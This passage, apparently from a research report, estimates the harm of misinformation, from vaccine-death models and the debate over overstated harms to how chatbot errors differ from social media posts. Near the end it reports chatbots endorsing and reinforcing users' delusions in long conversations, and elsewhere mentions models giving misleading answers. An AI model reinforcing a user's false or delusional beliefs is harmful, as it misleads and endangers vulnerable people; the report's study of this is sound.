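Allen and colleagues measured the effect of one headline at a time and added the effects together, assuming that a person's tenth sceptical headline does as much damage as the first. Loomba's experiment allows a rough check, because each participant saw five pieces of misinformation. At 1.5 points each, five items would lower vaccination intent by 7.5 points. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, Loomba's paper, reports falls of 6.2 points in the UK (interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 in the US (4.0 to 8.8), so simple addition is about right for five items. The comparison is loose because Loomba used a different control message and a different measure of intention.

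Adding up the effects of individual headlines is less plausible when someone sees many of them. If each headline lowered vaccination intentions by one point, seeing 80 would lower them by 80 points, which is impossible for someone who started at 30. The average user probably saw only two or three sceptical links, but some may have seen many more. The sum could be about right if views were spread evenly, but it would be well above the true total if a small group of people who already disliked vaccines accounted for most of the views. The number of people who saw each link doesn't show how views were distributed, because the same people may have seen many of the links.

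### Whether the effects last, and whether they occur on Facebook

The participants answered questions right after seeing a headline, but many Americans couldn't get a vaccine until weeks or months later. Porter and colleagues found that 39% of the effect of a fact-check remained after two weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% of a headline's effect remained when people made their decision, the estimate of 3 million would fall to 1.2 million. This isn't necessarily a better estimate, because seeing similar stories again might slow the fading.

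People probably pay less attention to a headline while scrolling through Facebook than in a paid survey, which would make the effects measured in the survey too large. But a Facebook post often comes from a friend and has comments endorsing it, which could make it more persuasive than the same headline in a survey. In the first experiment, the effect did not differ significantly between people who were keen on the vaccine and people who weren't, so it matters less if Facebook shows sceptical links mainly to sceptical people.

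The estimate also assumes that users would have seen neutral content if the links with sceptical headlines had not appeared. But some of the people who saw a newspaper story about a doctor's death on Facebook would have heard about it from television or relatives anyway, and they should not be counted in the harm caused by Facebook.

VaccineNation calls the estimate a lower bound because the data cover only links, not videos, photos or plain text posts. That is a good reason to think the estimate misses some harm, but it could still be too high if effects fade quickly or people barely notice most of the headlines they scroll past.

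### An estimate from vaccination records

Researchers can avoid having to infer behaviour from intentions by starting with vaccination records. Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) did this for Twitter in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*. They traced 26 million tweets to US counties and used a text classifier, which labelled 2.2 million of them as antivaccine. They then used the pattern of retweets between counties to estimate how much of this material reached each county. They fitted an epidemic model in which people willing to be vaccinated can become unwilling, and found that this happened faster where exposure was higher.

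Bollenbacher and colleagues estimate that antivaccine tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021 (interval 572,000 to 926,000). In their model, about 27 million Americans became unwilling to be vaccinated over the same period, so the tweets account for less than 3% of them. To estimate deaths, they multiplied the 750,000 by the death rate among unvaccinated people, 57 per 100,000, which gives about 430. They say that vaccination would have prevented 94% of these deaths, but their published figure seems to omit this adjustment, which would lower it to about 400. They call the total a lower bound because it excludes deaths among people the refusers infected and all deaths after August.

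This estimate assumes that nothing else turned people in the more exposed counties against vaccines. When the researchers shuffled the exposure figures between counties, the relationship disappeared, which suggests that it depends on which counties were exposed to the tweets. They also adjusted for each county's initial hesitancy and for the tendency of hesitant people to see more antivaccine tweets. But shuffling can't rule out that a popular local preacher or radio host turned against the vaccines and increased both refusals and retweets.

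### National totals of deaths and costs

The best-known national totals start from surveys of what people believe, without measuring exposure or persuasion. An expert panel commissioned a simulation of Canada's epidemic from March to November 2021 for the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023). In the survey behind the simulation, 7% of adults were reluctant to be vaccinated and another 7% refused, about 2.1 million people in each group. Among the reluctant, 34% agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, compared with 73% of the refusers. That makes about 2.2 million believers in the two groups, close to the 2.35 million in the simulation.

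The panel then supposed that all of these people had accepted vaccination as soon as they could get it. It also ran this scenario separately for people who agreed that vaccines cause many problems that are covered up, and for everyone aged 12 and over.

| Who accepts vaccination in the simulation | Extra people vaccinated | Deaths avoided | Hospital costs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who think COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated | 2,350,000 | 2,800 | $299 million |
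| Those who think vaccine problems are covered up | 3,233,000 | 2,900 | $372 million |
| Everyone | 4,328,000 | 3,000 | $387 million |

The estimate in the first row depends on the assumption that the belief was the only thing stopping these people from getting vaccinated. The panel's own survey makes this doubtful. Among refusers, 73% held the first belief and 85% held the second, so at least 58% held both. In the first version of the simulation, these people stop thinking that COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated and all get vaccinated, even though they still believe that doctors or officials are hiding the vaccine's dangers. Some people may also have refused for other reasons, such as distrust of the government, and adopted the belief to justify refusing. "Exaggerated" is also partly an opinion, which someone could hold without having come across any false information.

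The panel describes its figures as conservative because they leave out doctors' fees, long COVID and the infections that unvaccinated people passed on. Those omissions make the totals too low, but assuming that every believer would otherwise have been vaccinated makes them too high, and nobody knows which error is larger. The estimate of deaths also depends heavily on when people are vaccinated. In the second version, nearly 900,000 more people get vaccinated than in the first, but only about 100 more deaths are prevented. The panel attributes much of the benefit to vaccinating older people before the autumn wave.

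Sachiko Ozawa, who led the Canadian modelling, also worked on a similar estimate for the US. In *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations*, Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute 45,000 preventable deaths in 2021 (range 40,800 to 50,000) to vaccine misinformation. According to their conference abstract, *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*, the simulation used the prevalence of misinformation and hesitancy in each state and age group. The narrow range probably reflects uncertainty about the epidemic, such as how many people fell ill. If only half of those who believed misinformation would have accepted the vaccine without it, the true figure could be far outside the range.

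Epidemiology Monitor's *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information* reports that a Johns Hopkins centre estimated that voluntary non-vaccination in the US caused at least $1 billion of harm a day. The centre then explicitly assumed that misinformation and disinformation caused 5% to 30% of that harm. This gives $50 million to $300 million a day, a sixfold range that comes entirely from the assumed percentage.

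Attributing deaths to misinformation is even harder when a government reacts to it. In Japan, false reports of serious side effects from the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, led the government to stop actively recommending it. Vaccination coverage fell from 70% to 1%. The evidence to the UK committee cites an estimate that this drop will cause about 5,000 preventable deaths. The estimate includes the effect on parents who believed the reports and on parents who never received a recommendation, and the second group need not have believed anything false.

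## The dispute over whether misinformation's harms are overstated

In June 2024, Nature published a commentary arguing that online misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. A review in the same issue found that exposure to misinformation is low and mostly limited to a fringe. In Scientific American, Allen and Rand contrast the two papers and say most researchers agree that there is a major problem but disagree about what it is. If the sceptics are right, many estimates of misinformation's harm are too high, and so are any chatbot estimates based on them.

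### How many people see it

In their sceptical review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that alarming statistics often leave out how much other content people see. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 US election, but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around that election. Fake news sites make up about 0.1% of the media Americans consume when television is included.

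A small minority also accounts for most of the exposure.

| Content | Group | Group's share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% of users | 70% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, US, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |

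If 100 people saw 100 pieces of vaccine-sceptical content between them, in the proportions in the table, one person would see 85 and the other 99 would see 15 in total. The heavy reader would see more than 500 times as many as the average among the others.

Budak and colleagues think people's own demand explains this pattern better than platforms' algorithms do. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the far-right social network Parler went offline, but overall consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, because people moved to similar sites. Parler probably added little to what these people would have believed without it, so b₁ − b₀ was small for them.

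Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reply that misinformation is common enough to matter under any reasonably inclusive definition. Most of the studies that Budak and colleagues rely on classify whole websites as trustworthy or untrustworthy, so they don't count a misleading story in a respectable newspaper as exposure to misinformation. Yet on Facebook, unflagged links reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged ones. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that their sources miss such stories, but add that classifying whole sites can also overstate exposure, since much of what untrustworthy sites publish isn't false.

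A low average can also hide serious harm among the heaviest consumers. One per cent of Facebook's 233 million US users is 2.3 million people, and only a few of them could commit a massacre. Budak and colleagues agree, and want researchers and platforms to measure exposure among extremists, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest. They also expect people outside the US and Western Europe to see more false content, because platforms moderate less there. In 2020, only 13% of the time Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the US.

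The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Duncan Watts worked on both the sceptical review and the Facebook study that found mainstream headlines did a lot of damage.

### How many people believe it

Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi object to comparing misinformation to a virus, as if exposure were enough to infect someone. In their article, reproduced by Red Sails, they say the comparison treats audiences as passive and easily swayed, contrary to decades of research on communication. Baird and colleagues, who regard misinformation as a serious national risk, also cite extensive evidence that people are harder to persuade of claims that conflict with their beliefs.

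But this resistance has limits. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition makes a claim seem truer even when it contradicts what people already know.

PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* says that Altay and his co-authors address six misconceptions, three about how common misinformation is and three about its impact. One is that large numbers of people are misinformed, a belief that rests mainly on surveys. Surveys can exaggerate how common rare beliefs are because some people guess, tick boxes carelessly or give absurd answers as a joke. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 people believe a conspiracy theory and another 100 answer at random. About half of the random answers will be "agree", so the survey will find about 80 believers, or 8% instead of 3%. The error shrinks as a belief becomes more common and disappears when half of people hold it.

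Surveys also produce very different figures. Baird and colleagues cite a synthesis of 102 studies in which the prevalence of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in the general population ranged from 2.5% to 55.4%. The studies presumably covered different claims and countries, which would explain some of the variation, but a person estimating harm could justify almost any starting figure in that range by choosing which survey to use.

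This is a good objection to national totals that start from surveys, like the Canadian one, but a much weaker one to experiments. If people answer carelessly at the same rate in both groups, the errors cancel when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Careless answers can even make an effect look too small. If 10% of participants answer at random, a claim that raises belief by 10 points among the rest will seem to raise it by only 9. Studies that count deaths or vaccinations avoid the problem.

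### Whether belief causes behaviour

In *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (2023), Adams, Osman and colleagues examined 149 articles from fields including psychology, economics and law. They concluded that researchers had not yet reliably shown that misinformation causes bad behaviour, and that people may be mistaking correlation for cause.

People may instead adopt false beliefs to justify what they already want to do. In *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, Williams (2022) describes a marketplace that supplies social groups with rationalisations for the stories they favour. On this view, a man refuses a vaccine because he distrusts the government, then picks up a claim about microchips to defend his decision. In *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, Williams argues that misinformation is often a sign of a deeper public malaise that debunking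 and censorship won't cure.

Distrust could make q₁ − q₀, the difference between believers' and non-believers' chances of acting, look large even when belief has no effect. In a hypothetical case, distrustful people are more likely both to believe a false claim and to refuse a vaccine, but the belief changes nobody's decision.

| | Believers who refuse | Non-believers who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 distrustful people | 300 of 600 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
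| 1,000 trusting people | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Everyone | 305 of 700 (44%) | 245 of 1,300 (19%) |

A researcher who didn't measure trust would find that believers were 25 percentage points more likely to refuse, and might conclude that the claim caused the difference. Behaviour can also come before belief. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

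The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier adds that people often do little about the false things they say they believe. In 2016, a story spread that a Washington pizza restaurant was holding abused children captive. Many Americans told pollsters they believed something of the kind, but only one man went there with a rifle to free the children.

*Psychological interventions to combat misinformation*, from the British security research centre CREST, replies that something can result from wider social problems and still cause harm itself. A peanut is dangerous only to someone with an allergy, but without the peanut there would be no reaction. In the same way, a false claim may affect only people who already distrust doctors, and some of them might have been vaccinated if they had never heard it. When harm requires both distrust and a false claim, removing either would prevent it, so it makes little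 sense to ask what percentage each caused.

Natural experiments are a better answer to Adams and colleagues because these studies don't compare believers with non-believers. In Rwanda, hills blocked RTLM's radio signal regardless of what the villagers behind them thought of the Tutsi. Baird and colleagues also cite natural experiments on hate crimes and on compliance with COVID-19 rules as robust causal evidence. Adams and colleagues searched for the terms "misinformation" and "fake news" and mostly chose highly cited articles, so they could easily have missed studies that call their subject propaganda or a health scare.

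The sceptics are right that surveys comparing believers with non-believers can greatly exaggerate the effect of belief, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is no good evidence of an effect on behaviour.

### Narrow and broad definitions

How much misinformation there is depends on how it is defined, and Williams and other sceptics see problems with both narrow and broad definitions. Researchers can identify clear falsehoods fairly reliably, but most people see few of them. A definition that also covers true but misleading statements includes a good deal of ordinary journalism and politics, and researchers' judgements about what is misleading can be biased or wrong.

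Definitions based on expert opinion have a similar problem. The Pulitzer Center describes a scientific committee that began by defining misinformation as information that counters the scientific consensus. Its chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged that it is hard to say when a consensus exists and when dissent is legitimate. Adams and colleagues cite the debate over COVID-19's origins, in which people were too quick to label some hypotheses conspiracy theories.

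Van der Linden and colleagues look for signs of manipulation in a headline or claim, whoever published it and whether or not fact-checkers have examined it. This lets them include the Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor's death. They say the most problematic information is often misleading rather than completely false. But their approach requires more judgement than checking whether a statement is true.

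Baird and colleagues argue that critics sometimes exploit the vagueness of the word "misinformation" to discredit the whole field. Researchers can disagree about exactly what counts as misinformation without the word being meaningless, just as doctors can disagree about the threshold for high blood pressure.

In *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw blame differing definitions for some of the field's contradictory results. They say Budak and colleagues found little exposure in their review because they measured "click-bait". This isn't quite fair, since the review also covers extremist YouTube channels and a study that used trust ratings for 3,592 news sites. But Pasquetto and her co-authors are right that counting hyperpartisan stories from mainstream outlets would give a much higher figure for exposure. They recommend studying when and how misinformation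 affects particular communities, such as diaspora groups that governments target with propaganda, instead of asking whether it matters in general.

Researchers can partly avoid the dilemma by measuring effects. In the Facebook study, they estimated how much each widely shared vaccine link changed people's intentions to get vaccinated, without first deciding which links were misleading. But a change in intentions isn't always harmful. A true report that a vaccine can cause rare blood clots might persuade a young woman to choose a different vaccine, which could be a sensible decision. So someone still has to judge which changes are mistakes.

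### What a lack of evidence shows

The sceptics' opponents also argue that some of the most informative experiments would be unethical. Baird and colleagues point out that researchers can't expose a random half of the population to disinformation during a real election, and that platforms withhold much of the data that might substitute for such an experiment. They conclude that a gap in the evidence doesn't mean there is no harm.

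A null result can be evidence against an effect if the study had a good chance of detecting one. Suppose an effect of d = 0.2 and no effect seem equally likely beforehand, and studies have a 5% false positive rate.

| Study | Probability of the effect after a null result |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of detecting it | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 17% |
| 40% chance of detecting it | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39% |
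| No study | 50% |

Many trials of health misinformation are closer to the second row than the first, so their null results should change our minds only a little. Sceptics have some better evidence about politics. Budak and colleagues cite a study that found no link between seeing Russian tweets and changes in voting, as well as a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some users in the experiment saw posts in date order instead of the algorithm's order. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. The extra exposure may have been too small to matter, and the experiment wasn't about health.

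Experiments also capture repeated exposure poorly. They usually show people a claim once or twice, whereas people outside the laboratory may hear it for years. Baird and colleagues warn that constant repetition can make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. Budak and colleagues reply that effects on beliefs tend to fade quickly, so they are less likely to build up in people who see misinformation only occasionally. These positions are compatible, because most people see little misinformation and a few see it all the time.

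### Where the field stands

The most recent broad assessment is a review that Baird and colleagues published in May 2026. They call false and misleading information a systemic national risk but recommend a "measured approach" to harm to individuals. Some of the experts they consulted warned against assuming that misinformation does more harm now than it used to. Others pointed to clear cases of severe harm, such as life-threatening outcomes from false health information. Of the 228 reviews that Baird and colleagues found, 61% concerned health and only about 10% dealt with individual behaviour.

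The assessment is not entirely independent of the dispute. Baird and colleagues thank 11 experts, three of whom (John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden) wrote the reply to the sceptics with Ecker. They thank none of the sceptics discussed above. This makes the assessment especially persuasive where it agrees with the sceptics, such as on the difficulty of changing people's minds.

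### The sceptics on generative AI

Some sceptics have applied their arguments to AI. *Misinformation reloaded?* argues that fears about generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that AI's predicted effects had not appeared and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. Their summary for the Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and elections*, gives as one reason that mass persuasion is inherently difficult. If most people see little misinformation because they don't want it, producing more of it more cheaply shouldn't change much.

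That reasoning applies best to propaganda that people make with AI and push at voters who didn't ask for it, and less well to a voter who asks a chatbot what time the polls close. The evidence is also from 2024, and Hendrix (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections.

### Whether the arguments work for chatbots

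On social media, the people who see the most falsehoods are often looking for them. Chatbots' errors also reach people who want the truth. Suppose that someone receives 50 answers a year and that 1.5% of answers contain a consequential false statement, the lower end of the rough range for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If errors fell at random, the chance of receiving at least one in a year would be

1 − 0.985^50 ≈ 53%

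The true figure is probably lower, because errors cluster in difficult subjects. But most of these errors would then go to people with rare illnesses or complicated taxes, who have no particular desire for false information.

People who asked sincere questions could also get dangerous answers before chatbots. Baird and colleagues cite a review of 44 studies of public information on first aid and resuscitation. All but one of the studies found errors or omissions, and 11 found advice that could directly cause injury or death. This is more evidence that people are exposed to misinformation without seeking it out, but the bad advice from other sources also makes the counterfactual worse, which lowers *a*.

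People's resistance to unwelcome messages also protects them less against chatbots' false statements. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have no opinion for the answer to contradict. Unsure participants in Jones's experiments usually accepted the adviser's answer, regardless of its record. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that the qualities that make chatbots useful may also let them bypass the checks people normally apply to what others tell them. This is only a hypothesis, and people who know nothing about a subject may instead accept an answer because they have no reason to doubt it.

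The argument that false beliefs are only symptoms also fails for many practical questions. A parent who gives a child too much paracetamol because a chatbot got the dose wrong was trying to give the right dose, not rationalising a grievance. The parent would have given the right dose if the chatbot had supplied it.

But *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) argues that people commonly bring prior beliefs to chatbots and ask leading questions. The sceptics' argument still applies to someone who has already decided to refuse a vaccine and wants a justification, and a false answer may change little. A chatbot may even be less likely than a forum to provide that justification, since models in the June voting audit rarely endorsed the disputed claims in leading questions.

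Defining misinformation is less of a problem when a question has a right answer. An auditor can check whether a chatbot gave the correct registration deadline without deciding whether the reply is manipulative. *New sources of inaccuracy* places AI's fabricated answers at the boundary of what scholars call misinformation, partly because a model has no intent to deceive, but the lack of intent doesn't reduce the harm. The problem of definition returns when a chatbot gives a true but misleading answer, as GPT-4o could even when Costello's team told it to be truthful.

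Researchers know even less about repeated exposure to chatbots than to posts. Baird and colleagues note that fact-checkers, journalists and regulators can't see people's private conversations with AI companions, so a shortage of documented injuries is weak evidence that chatbots do little harm. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) are more worried than Simon and Altay. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, they argue that advances in AI threaten humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. Their co-authors include Costello, Hackenburg and Rand, who have run experiments on persuasion.

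## How a chatbot answer differs from a social media post

Estimates of harm based on social media posts could be too high or too low for chatbots, depending on how the two kinds of message differ. The table compares a false statement in a chatbot's answer with the same statement in a post.

| Feature of chatbot answers | Effect on harm per false statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks, often just before a decision | Raises it | Inferred |
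| Users rarely open the sources | Raises it compared with web search; unclear compared with posts | Clicks measured, harm inferred |
| The user can question the answer | Lowers it, probably only a little | Partly measured |
| Few other people see the answer | Lowers it | Inferred |
| One model can repeat an error to many users | Same on average, but very large harms become likelier | Similarity of errors measured, harm inferred |
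| User and chatbot can reinforce a false belief | Raises it for a few users | Correlation in a small sample |
| Answers are longer than headlines, conversational and usually right | Raises it | Measured for belief |

### Who starts the exchange

A social media post reaches people who were looking at something else, and many of them scroll past it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants the answer and often has a decision to make. A false statement that two painkillers are safe together is more dangerous to a person about to take both than to someone who sees it while scrolling through a feed. When the person makes the decision, the answer's effect has also had less time to fade than the effect of a post read weeks earlier.

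Nobody seems to have compared how the same false statement affects people who asked for the information and people who didn't. The statement could do less harm to those who asked, because people who care enough to ask may also check the answer.

### How often people check

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI Overview, a summary that appears with the results, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to the page. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

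In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid Google's AI summaries at random from some of the 1,065 Americans in their experiment. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made an average of 0.38 clicks on unpaid results, compared with 0.61 when it was hidden, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. Random assignment rules out the possibility that clicks were lower only because Google shows summaries mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. People who could see the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches.

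People leave ChatGPT for other websites even less often. Using US desktop records from October 2024 to July 2025, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain many questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. But many sessions, such as those spent drafting an email, involve nothing to check. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and on the other systems' references less often.

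Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people check an answer, because a person can open a new tab or ask a pharmacist without clicking a link. Ordinary search doesn't guarantee checking either. As many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website, according to UCLA Anderson Review. These studies also compare AI answers with search rather than with social media.

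Some chatbot answers give the reader no sources to click on. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of 1,140 AI answers about mental health, found that 7.3% of all the answers and 14.5% of ChatGPT's had no citations. A chatbot that cites sources more often is not necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. The test covered only six models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between citations and accuracy.

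Trust in a chatbot makes its errors harder to correct. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer, while people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to.

### When searching makes things worse

Checking can also strengthen a false belief. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles that professional fact-checkers also judged. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before deciding, which raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%.

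In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Belief in false articles rose by 6.6 to 7.1 points, even when people searched months after publication. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false.

In the fifth experiment, people had to search, and belief rose by 10.7 points. A browser extension recorded their Google results. Belief rose among people whose results included many unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues did not assign the results at random, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

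The words people typed help explain who saw unreliable results. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included this phrase returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so people searching for it mostly found sites repeating the claim.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, so it isn't harmful overall. Results also vary between studies. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online (the average fell from 2.2 to 1.9). Participants' own research also reduced false beliefs in the political trials by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, probably because reliable information is easier to find on their subjects than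 on the new or obscure stories that Aslett's participants mostly looked up.

A person who checks a chatbot's false statement by pasting its wording into a search engine could be misled in the same way, especially if the chatbot took the claim from an unreliable page. This is an inference, because Aslett and colleagues tested news articles, not chatbot answers.

### Whether questioning an answer corrects it

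Unlike a social media post, a chatbot can respond when a user objects or asks again. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested whether this helps, using 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had got wrong twice in the same chat. Asking again in further rounds fixed at most three of the errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Giving the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of them. Users can therefore usually get a correction if they already know the answer, but those users need it least. The questions were deliberately hard cases, and larger models may do better, particularly if they can search the web.

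People seem to accept a correction if one comes. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself. Belief in the claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no detectable difference between the three sources.

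People who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups. For this reason, Sen and Lee recommend that chatbots correct their own mistakes. But keeping users' trust only benefits them if the chatbot is reliable. A user impressed by one correction may be more likely to believe the next error, and the experiment did not run long enough to test this. The researchers also scripted both the error and the correction, whereas a real chatbot may never detect its error.

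Other readers can object to a false post in the comments, and fact-checkers can label it, but nobody else sees a private chat. A developer can fix a chatbot's error for future users, but people who already received the wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong.

### Whether the falsehood spreads

People can share a false post with thousands of others in one tap. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* cites research that found misinformation spreads "significantly farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, and spreads further only if that person repeats or copies it.

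If each person who sees a falsehood passes it on to an average of r new people, with r below 1, then the total number reached for each original viewer is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose that r, the average number of new people each person passes a claim to, is 0.5 for a post and 0.05 for a chatbot's answer. For each original viewer, the post eventually reaches 2 people, including that viewer, and the answer reaches about 1.05. These values are invented, and there seems to be no good measurement of how often people repeat what chatbots tell them. Costello's participants seemed more cautious about posting a new belief than about holding it.

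Chatbots can also slow the spread of falsehoods from elsewhere. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checks of real photographs with false captions on about 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore. All three forms of fact-check (a chatbot, a written explanation and a list of links) made people slightly less willing to share the false claims (d of about 0.12). The chatbot also made people slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, but this advantage was gone a week later.

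### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot the same question and it has a 1% chance of being wrong. If each answer is right or wrong independently, about 10,000 people get a wrong answer, give or take a couple of hundred. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all million people do. The expected number is 10,000 either way, so the formula for H gives the same result, but in the second case a single mistake can reach everyone, as it would in a broadcast.

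Whether errors are scattered or shared matters most when harm grows faster than the number of people misled. Scattered errors about polling places affect supporters of every party and largely cancel out in the result, but the same number of errors in one close district could decide the election. Medical errors don't cancel out, because a child who gets too much paracetamol is no better off if another child gets too little. A shared medical error could still do extra damage by sending everyone to buy the same scarce drug. But a mistake that a million people see is also more likely to be noticed.

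How often a model repeats an error to different users depends on the question. All 81 errors in *Not One Belief* recurred in fresh chats, which are roughly what a second user would get. Medical advice can vary more, because people describe the same illness differently, as two participants in Bean's trial did with a brain bleed.

Different models also make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on a set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. That comparison exaggerates the similarity somewhat, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone. More accurate models had more similar errors, so as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones that remain.

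In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for people is 0.1 to 0.3, though it comes from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome that surprises one sensible forecaster will surprise others. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on the website Metaculus. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models.

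Correlated errors make a second chatbot less useful as a check. If two models each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second accepts a false claim that the first has accepted is

p + ρ(1 − p)

If two models each get 5% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, the second would repeat only 5% of the first one's mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models with freely downloadable weights and inferred from their internal activity which claims they accepted. By one method, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. With the same 5% error rate, the second model would repeat 39% of the first one's mistakes if they were from the same family and 30% if they were not. Consulting another company's chatbot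 would therefore expose about 70% of errors, compared with 95% if errors were independent.

In the tests, mixing model families barely helped. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families, and a second method showed no benefit. Choosing models for how differently they write may work slightly better. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with groups of five models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, and majority votes in those groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in other groups of similar ability.

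A viral post is identical for everyone who sees it, and chatbots' errors are no more uniform than that, but they are more uniform than the mistakes of thousands of separate doctors, pharmacists and relatives. If people ask a few similar models instead of those advisers, the same error is more likely to reach a very large number of people, even if the average error rate falls.

### Long conversations

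A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has said, while a post stays the same whatever its reader thinks. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how false beliefs develop in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many came to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery. About 15% of user messages and 29% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, meaning something impossible or wildly implausible.

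Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it included only the user's influence on the chatbot. Users had a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first and lasted longer.

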